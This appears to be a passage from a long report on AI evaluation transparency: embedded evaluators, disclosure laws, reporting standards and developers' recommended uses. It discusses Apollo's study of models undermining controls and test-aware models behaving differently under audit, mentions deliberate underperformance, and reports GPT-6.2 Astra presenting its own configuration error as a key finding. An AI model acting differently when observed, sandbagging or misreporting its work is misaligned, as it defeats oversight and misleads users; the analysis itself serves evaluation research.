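Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of this work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement.

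The right matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. Suppose that models tried to undermine OpenAI's controls three times during internal use, and that Apollo could search only a random tenth of the records. The chance of missing all three would be

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

With half the records, it would be 12.5%. "We found no attempts" would be weak evidence in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second. Readers can tell which case applies only if Apollo can disclose how much it saw.

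OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some value for readers, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the claim. It also lets OpenAI hold back an embarrassing fact by refusing to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

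### Models that recognise a test

Another reason for deeper access, according to Apollo, is that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic reports that the model treated its situation as a test in 43% of audit transcripts. The company doesn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't judge from the percentage alone how far to trust the audit.

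Suppose the audit found misconduct in 2% of all transcripts. If recognising a test made no difference, the rate would also be 2% in situations that the model took to be real. But if the model always behaved well when it recognised a test, all the misconduct would have come from the other 57% of transcripts. The rate in those would be

$$\frac{2\%}{0.57} \approx 3.5\%$$

A model might also misbehave more in a test because it believes nobody can get hurt, in which case the real rate would be below 2%. Anthropic could publish separate rates for the two groups of transcripts, but the comparison would be imperfect because the scenarios that look like tests may also be the most likely to prompt misbehaviour. Running the same scenarios without the suspicious details would give better evidence, though a model may still recognise a test without mentioning it.

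Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying records of real work. Apollo plans to examine how OpenAI uses its own models internally. Those tasks are real, though a model could still suspect it is being tested. METR will have access to transcripts and monitoring records from the training run it studies.

Recognising a test affects benchmark scores differently. A model that recognises a test can still solve the problems, so its score is usually a fair measure of what it can do. The score would be too low if the model deliberately underperformed, and it could mislead a customer if the model works more carefully in tests than in ordinary use.

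### Publication terms for METR's work

METR has worked under several kinds of agreement with the two companies.

| METR's work | The developer's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text. | For Sol, METR didn't change its conclusions or tone. |
| Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off. | METR published the final text but not the draft. |
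| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review. | Anthropic made no redactions. |
| Automated research section of the same report | Anthropic could redact non-public information. | METR described all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. |
| Acceleration assessment | Anthropic could redact non-public information. | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
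| Embedded work at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions. | Anthropic announced the arrangement in October 2026. |
| Embedded work at OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. | OpenAI announced the arrangement in November 2026. |

Readers can't reliably judge an evaluator's freedom by how much text was removed. The acceleration assessment is heavily redacted, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where evidence was missing. The evaluations in Anthropic's system cards have no visible gaps, although Anthropic could edit the drafts. METR's sign-off offers some protection, since METR could have refused to approve text it disagreed with.

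Readers should also check when the evaluator did the work, not just when the report came out. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 were already old when customers got the model, and a delay under OpenAI's rules could have the same effect.

### What this work covers

Most of these projects concern alignment, safeguards, monitoring or the speed of research, so a reader can't assume that an embedded evaluator has checked the benchmark table in a system card. Similarly, according to its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and engaged outside evaluators to inform its judgements about systemic risks and its decision to launch.

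The acceleration assessment used many benchmark scores, but METR took those of the unreleased models from Anthropic's records.

Employee-like access would make a proper check much easier. An evaluator could count how many times the developer ran each test and see whether it reported all the results. At Anthropic, an evaluator could also search the training data for the paper abstracts behind ArXivMath, or count the answers Anthropic had marked wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. For a benchmark score, a repeatable test would mean running the same model snapshot with the same harness, effort setting and grader, and publishing the result for each task.

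## What developers must disclose and what they leave out

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules about the documents that accompany an advanced model. These rules concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and barely cover the scores for coding, mathematics and office work that customers compare.

### California's transparency report

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the release date, the supported languages and output types, the model's "intended uses", and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on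 its use. A system card with this information counts as the report.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

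SB 53 doesn't mention benchmarks, harnesses or numbers of trials, so a developer can comply without publishing any coding scores. The law bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Publishing an inflated coding score violates neither ban, though general laws against deceptive advertising might apply.

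SB 53 also requires little disclosure about outside evaluators. A large developer must summarize how far they were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any, and the summary doesn't have to include their names, their findings or the terms they worked under. The one sentence about METR in the summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card would arguably have met this requirement even without the text on page 40 that qualifies it.

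The law does cover some scores. A virology or hacking test measures a skill that some customers want, and its results can also be evidence about catastrophic risk. If a large developer uses such a score in its risk assessment, it must summarise the result, but it doesn't have to disclose the reasoning effort or the margin of error.

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, because no outsider has to verify what developers publish, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes an expert report that California commissioned, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and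 called for independent verification.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives readers of benchmark tables nothing beyond what California's law already requires. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list almost word for word, including intended uses and the extent of third-party involvement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical.

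The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

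The auditor will be in a stronger position than METR, which has negotiated its access and its right to publish separately for each project. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and an appropriately redacted copy.

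But the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, not the accuracy of a score table. The two overlap only in the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the audit covers. If a developer cites a low hacking score as evidence that its model is safe, the auditor may have to ask whether the test was any good. The auditor has no such reason to look at SWE-bench Pro, and the law doesn't require anyone to rerun a test.

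MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models, which they can meet by following the voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

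The Code's transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They fill in a standard form, reproduced in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for regulators or for companies that build products on the model. Those companies receive their items automatically, but regulators have to request theirs. The public isn't a recipient. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires public disclosure, while the comparable EU duties require disclosure to regulators.

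The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters say in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies. These companies send regulators a detailed report before release and publish a summary if needed. The summary contains "high-level descriptions" of the risk results and safeguards, according to the Code as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

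This chapter also requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests, which means drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible, for example by adjusting the computation, harness, tools and prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement. The same choices affect ordinary benchmark scores, but the rule covers only tests for severe risks, where developers have different incentives. They want high scores on coding benchmarks, so they have good reason to build good harnesses for them, but a low score is more convenient on a weapons test, and a weak harness makes one easy to get.

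Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models for severe risks, and give those evaluators adequate access to the models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of such access, including the model's chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't spell out what counts as adequate. The requirement doesn't apply to companies that can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or to models already shown to be similarly safe to another model.

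Similarity under the second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki. If so, a score that understates a new model's capability could make it look no more capable than one outsiders have already examined, and the developer could skip the outside evaluation.

| Rule | Outside evaluators | Ordinary benchmark scores |
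|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers summarise how far they were involved | No requirement |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | No requirement |
| Illinois | Same as California, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No requirement |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Independent evaluators test for severe risks, with two exemptions | Not part of the public summary as described above |

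There is a reasonable case for leaving ordinary benchmarks out of the law. SWE-bench Verified went from the standard test to a discredited one in about eighteen months, so a statute that named it would soon have been out of date. Customers can also get ordinary scores from Artificial Analysis or Vals AI, whereas nobody outside can easily check a weapons assessment. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests, but a weaker one against requiring a developer that advertises a score to state the harness, effort, number of trials and model version, since those remain relevant whichever benchmark is in use.

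### Three model reports and the STREAM standard

Even on severe risks, where the legal duties are strongest, developers have left out a lot. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups.

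| Part of STREAM | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what did the grading, and how anyone checked it |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability |
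| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Two of the three researchers usually graded each test independently, and all three settled disagreements. The companies could object before the grades became final. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one biology test in the o3 report and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

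The companies could improve their reports a good deal just by copying each other, since at least one company had partly or fully met the standard somewhere for 16 of 23 criteria. For example, on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

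None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz was asking for the last of these when he wanted to know which number on the biology tests would have been high enough.

The virology test shows how much one missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1, which looks like no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version, which is easier, probably hid the improvement because both models were close to the highest score it could register. OpenAI disclosed the format but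 didn't discuss how it might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have cited it.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. Google's chart showed that the new model was somewhat better than the old one, but not how it compared with experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts on the virology test, since they took a harder version than the model did.

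Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is almost 9 points, so the result would be rather imprecise even if the report had described the questions clearly.

All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they naturally think its criteria are the right ones. STREAM came out after the three reports, so the companies weren't ignoring it when they wrote them. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, which suggests that typical reports were worse. They also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and three documents from 2025 can't show what the same companies disclose now.

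### Missing settings in 101,843 results

The Evaluation Cards project is far broader but much less detailed. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,843 results on 635 benchmarks from developers, leaderboards and other testers, and used software to attach four signals to them.

| Signal | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has a minimum of settings for rerunning the test | 96.5% lack at least one setting |
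| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description is filled in for each benchmark | The median is 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and the benchmark's known risks | For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party did |
| Comparability | Whether setups differ, and whether scores differ by more than 5% | Scores differ by that much in 94 of 181 groups with results from several organisations |

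The settings missing most often were the limit on the model's output length (95.6%) and the temperature, which controls randomness (93.9%). For tests of agents, every record lacked a description of the agent's plan of work and its limits. At 10.7% completeness, about three of 28 fields are filled in, including the score, which is always filled in.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. The zero probably understates what developers disclose. Anthropic's cards, for example, state the effort level, the number of trials and the use of default randomness settings. Reuel and colleagues built their collection by converting existing data files and copying leaderboards, among other methods, so a setting that a developer disclosed in a footnote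 deep in a long document may be missing from it. The finding is therefore better evidence that the settings are hard to find than that developers never publish them.

A result can also satisfy the reproducibility signal and still be impossible to reproduce. For an ordinary test, the signal requires developers to report only the temperature and the output limit, not the hardware or the reasoning effort.

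On comparability, the figure of 94 out of 181 needs some care. Among all the model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% show a difference above the threshold. The rate is far higher among the 181 groups because those contain results from several organisations on the same metric, which is where a disagreement can show up at all. The threshold ignores chance, too. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once on the same 198 questions, with the spread of difficulty from Miller's example. The standard error of the difference is

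$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1/6}{198}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

Their scores would then differ by more than 5 points about one time in five, even with identical setups. Chance explains some of the disagreements, but probably fewer than half, because many benchmarks have more questions and many testers run each benchmark more than once.

Some disagreements come from ambiguous benchmark names. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to the full benchmark or to part of it. Evaluation Cards traces this claim to Artificial Analysis' accuracy figure on MATH-500, a smaller set. The summary view in Evaluation Cards is for readers without technical training. If a prompt setting is missing, it displays a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

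Dhar and colleagues found similar gaps when they filled in a one-page card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They listed 11 ability scores but couldn't enter the metric for six of them. The fields for safety tests and outside risk assessments stayed empty. Anyone can download this model, so outsiders can at least run the missing tests themselves.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, as well as about benchmarks. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so part of the drop may not be due to companies becoming more secretive.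 A high total is also weak evidence of good benchmark reporting, because a company can earn most of its points in other areas.

### Late and missing documents

All of these surveys depend on what someone has published. Reed and colleagues noted that some companies had released no report for their flagship models, or had disclosed too little about chemical and biological tests to be worth comparing. AI Frontiers found that companies provided model cards inconsistently and that many cards left out safety tests altogether.

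Even some large companies published model cards late. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The version that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. Customers had been using both models for weeks before the cards came out, and the press had already reported the launch scores.

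SB 53 now forbids this delay for any model above its computing threshold, because the developer must publish the transparency report by the time of release. Calling a release experimental wouldn't obviously exempt it. The law exempts giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, and a version that the whole public can use for its own work doesn't fit that description well. But the law doesn't require the report to include benchmark details, so a developer could publish the intended uses and risk summaries on launch day and add those details a month later or leave them out entirely.

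If a developer publishes no system card, outsiders can still measure the model's scores once it is available, as METR and the American government's centre have done with Chinese models. But they can't find out how many versions the developer tried, which results it left out or whether it trained on the test questions. For a model that most people can't use, such as Mythos 5.1, the card may be almost the only source of information about it.

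### The reasons for withholding detail

Security is the best reason to withhold details of a test, though it doesn't apply to tests of spreadsheet work or bug fixing. A realistic question about making a pathogen may itself be dangerous, and a full account of how testers got good answers out of a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts of a sample question, such as the pathogen's name, as OpenAI has done before.

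Trade secrets can justify withholding some details. A harness that raises a model's score by several points is valuable, and a company may not want rivals to copy its prompts. Reed and colleagues propose that the developer show the full details to an independent party, which would then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation when a report leaves out sensitive details. The reader must then rely on the outsider's judgement, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. It is hard to see, though, what a rival would gain from the number of trials or the effort setting.

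Developers also worry about contamination, with good reason, since releasing a model's complete solutions to a private benchmark would make it more likely. A single sample question carries much less risk. A list of which numbered tasks the model passed carries almost none, because it contains neither the questions nor the answers.

Disclosure takes more work when the information doesn't already exist. Running more trials can require a lot of computation. Five attempts at each of FrontierSWE v2's 34 tasks, at up to 20 hours each, could take up to 3,400 hours for one model. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't want a reporting standard to force heavy computation on developers. Filling in forms by hand is also tedious, and Reuel and colleagues observe that such documentation has never caught on widely. But the software that runs a test already has the settings, so exporting them with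 the results should take very little work. Machine-readable files would also help prevent settings from being lost when results move from the card to a collection like Evaluation Cards.

For most ordinary benchmarks, none of the four reasons justifies leaving out the model version, harness, effort, number of trials or results for each task. The case for secrecy is much stronger for weapons tests, which are the ones the laws cover.

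The laws also have stricter rules for redacting information than for leaving it out. In all three states, a developer that removes information from a required document to protect trade secrets or security must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But a developer doesn't have to explain leaving out a benchmark setting that the laws don't require.

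## What a developer's recommended uses show about a model's abilities

Intended uses are among the few things that California requires a developer to state about a frontier model. Developers also voluntarily publish plenty of advice about which of their models to use for which work. This advice is usually sensible, but it is weak evidence of ability because it depends so much on prices and on what else the company sells. A buyer who finds thirty benchmark scores hard to weigh may still prefer to rely on it, assuming that a company wouldn't recommend a model for programming unless it programmed well.

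### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training in programming. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends it "only for agentic coding tasks in Codex or Codex-like environments", meaning tasks where the model edits files and runs programs itself. A guide for developers (OpenAI, 2025) widens this slightly to "agentic and interactive coding use cases".

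Training and product range probably explain this advice. Price can't, because GPT-5-Codex cost developers the same as GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), the company had trained the model on real coding tasks, and it already had GPT-5 for everything else. The launch post supports the advice on coding with tests of bug fixing, large rewrites and code review. It describes no tests of other work, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5-Codex was worse than GPT-5 at tasks like summarising a contract or whether OpenAI just saw no reason to offer it for them.

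OpenAI currently recommends its models according to the difficulty of the task and the cost of the model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as the efficient one "for everyday work".

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it told customers to start with the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work (Alamo, 2026, *You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model*). It described Fable 5.2 as "best for the most ambitious, open-ended technical work". *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, covers the whole range of Claude models, and Mowshowitz summarises it in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Prices are per million output tokens (words or parts of words).

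| Model | What Anthropic recommends it for | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Simple jobs in large numbers, such as sorting messages | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Well-defined everyday tasks, and replies that a person is waiting for | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Most tasks, at medium effort | About $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The hardest technical projects in coding, finance and science | $40 |
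| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity and life-science research, for verified users | $40 |

The price doubles at each step from Sonnet to Fable, and the recommended work gets harder. The list of recommended uses is probably a good guide for a customer who wants to control costs. But Anthropic could have published the same list if Fable were only slightly better than Opus. The list compares Fable only with Anthropic's other models, so it doesn't establish that Fable can do the hardest work, or that Fable does that work better than a rival's model.

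Speed also affects the recommendations. Osmani suggests Sonnet at low or medium effort when someone is waiting for an answer, but warns that a faster setup "can miss more". Test results seem to play some part too. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still scores higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests of professional work, so recommending Opus for office work fits both the scores and the prices.

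Liability may explain how some recommendations are worded. OpenAI advises customers to use Codex's code reviews only in addition to human reviews. This is good advice, and it also gives the company some protection if Codex misses a serious bug. Where the law requires developers to state a model's intended uses, the existence of the statement is no evidence of ability, because they have to write one for a poor model too.

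### How much a recommendation should change a reader's mind

As with METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, a recommendation is evidence of an ability only so far as the developer would have been less likely to make it if the ability were missing. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a certain job. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that developers recommend 95% of the models that can do the job and 80% of those that can't. After a recommendation, the probability that the model can do the job is

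$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

The reader learns very little from the recommendation. If 90% of able models and only 10% of the others pass a test, passing it would raise the probability that a model is able from 50% to 90%. The recommendation multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while passing the test multiplies them by 9. It would take about 13 such recommendations to match one test, each from someone who had judged the model independently, which excludes resellers and reviewers who repeat the launch post.

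The 80% is the important number, and readers can roughly estimate it by asking what the developer would have written about a disappointing flagship. The developer would probably still have recommended it for hard projects, since it had no better model to offer.

Suppose also that developers warn against the job for 1% of the models that can do it and 10% of those that can't, and otherwise don't mention it.

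| What the reader learns | How often, if the model can do the job | How often, if it can't | Probability that it can, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer recommends the model for the job | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| The developer doesn't mention the job | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| The developer warns against the job | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| The model passes the test | 90% | 10% | 90% |

In this example, a warning is about as informative as the test, because sellers seldom turn customers away without a reason.

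The second row is the least reliable, because it depends on how many models the company sells. A company with a wide range will leave most jobs off each model's list, including jobs the model does well. If it leaves a job out for 85% of the models that can do it well and 95% of those that can't, the omission only lowers the probability that a model can do the job well from 50% to 47%. This probably applies to GPT-5-Codex, since OpenAI had another model to recommend for anything except coding.

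### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%.

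A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and someone still has to find and correct every mistake. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who missed the error would have been worse off than without the experiment.

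Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of ability.

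OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". A customer might expect such outputs to be ready to use, but those at Epoch AI were not. Epoch AI is only one research group, though, so its standards don't represent the whole economy's, and OpenAI may have had other professions in mind.

The result also makes the models look a little less useful than they are, because removing tasks that models can do leaves the ones they are more likely to fail. Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

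A single index score can hide large differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. It set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

The pattern seems to continue with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Their ranking differs from Epoch AI's, probably because the two used different tasks. A customer with a hard software project would have reason to consider another model, but couldn't tell that from the advice to use Astra "for your hardest projects".

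### Models that can do more than their recommended uses

A recommendation can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In the post that recommends GPT-5-Codex only for coding, OpenAI says it will treat the model as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry and has added safeguards. OpenAI had already taken this precaution with GPT-5, so it isn't evidence from a test. But OpenAI evidently didn't assume that training a model to program had removed its knowledge of biology.

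Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the model as strongest at "well-scoped everyday tasks", fixing bugs and making polished documents. The post reports that it scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's flagship at the start of that month, had scored 55.8%. Aleinikov's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that Sonnet also beat Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, at half the price.

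Anthropic may still be right to recommend Opus for "complex work requiring careful judgment", because a benchmark scored by software may not measure judgement well. The recommendation also gives customers a reason to keep paying for Opus. Sonnet 5.5's safeguards are better evidence of its abilities than the recommendation is. It was the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards and fallbacks, because Anthropic considered its hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 5.

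### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model with broad abilities and a narrow stated use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to a limited number of partners "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". Someone who took this as a description of the model's abilities would have wrongly concluded that it was a specialised security program.

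According to the system card, it was a general-purpose model that was much better than its predecessors at software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and research. It scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without web search, compared with a previous best of 46.4%. Anthropic limited access largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, including previously unknown ones in major operating systems and web browsers. Partners could use this skill to repair their software, but attackers could use it too.

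According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's scaling policy, its own set of safety rules, did not require the restriction. The company gave up sales it was free to make, so the decision is stronger evidence of what it believed than an ordinary recommendation would be.

The restriction on Mythos Preview still doesn't measure the model's abilities. *How good is Mythos?* compares its published results with those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public. On CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The models did about equally well on these tests, though only Mythos Preview's developer restricted its model.

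Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a larger advance in exploiting security flaws, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, but considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. Anthropic could have restricted the model whether it was one month ahead or seven, so a reader who wanted to know the size of the lead had to look at tests like these.

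Recommended uses can also change quickly even if abilities stay the same. By June, Anthropic was offering Fable 5, a model of the same class, to programmers and office workers as well as security teams.

### When recommended uses are good evidence

A developer's statements deserve the most trust when they could hurt its sales. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and reports mostly negative feedback from users, who found that Astra often misjudged what they wanted. Altman had strong reason to praise the model, so his concession is better evidence of a weakness than a rival's complaint would be.

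Anthropic's advice to start with Opus 5.5 is a milder case. The company earns more per token from Fable 5.2, so its claim that most tasks don't need Fable is believable. But the advice isn't entirely against its interest, because a customer with a smaller bill may stay longer. Standard warnings are weaker evidence. If a company tells users of every model to check the output, they can't learn anything about a particular model from the warning.

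A developer's recommendation may also rest on experience that outsiders can't see. OpenAI found that on the shortest tenth of its employees' requests, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, while on the longest tenth it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. These results, which no public benchmark would have shown, support OpenAI's claim that the model suits both quick exchanges and long projects.

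Customer trials are useful when the reader knows how the developer chose them. In its launch post for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says a tester converted 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that would have taken a team weeks. It doesn't name the tester in that passage. A company with a hundred early testers can choose the most impressive story, and many of the other trials may have failed.

A named customer has more to lose by exaggerating. In OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, Silas Alberti of Cognition says the model achieved leading results on Cognition's internal benchmark in Cognition's own harness. Cognition would annoy its customers if it gave them a poor model. But the endorsement includes no score, and outsiders can't run the benchmark.

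Recommended uses can also help a reader decide which scores to look for. Given OpenAI's advice on GPT-5-Codex, the most relevant tests are those in which a model edits and runs code, preferably in the Codex harness. For Sonnet 5.5, the mention of documents, slides and spreadsheets makes GDPval-AA relevant, and the model scored two points below Opus 5.5 on that test. If a developer recommends a model for finance but reports no finance test, a customer can ask for results from one.

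### How a developer could make a recommendation checkable

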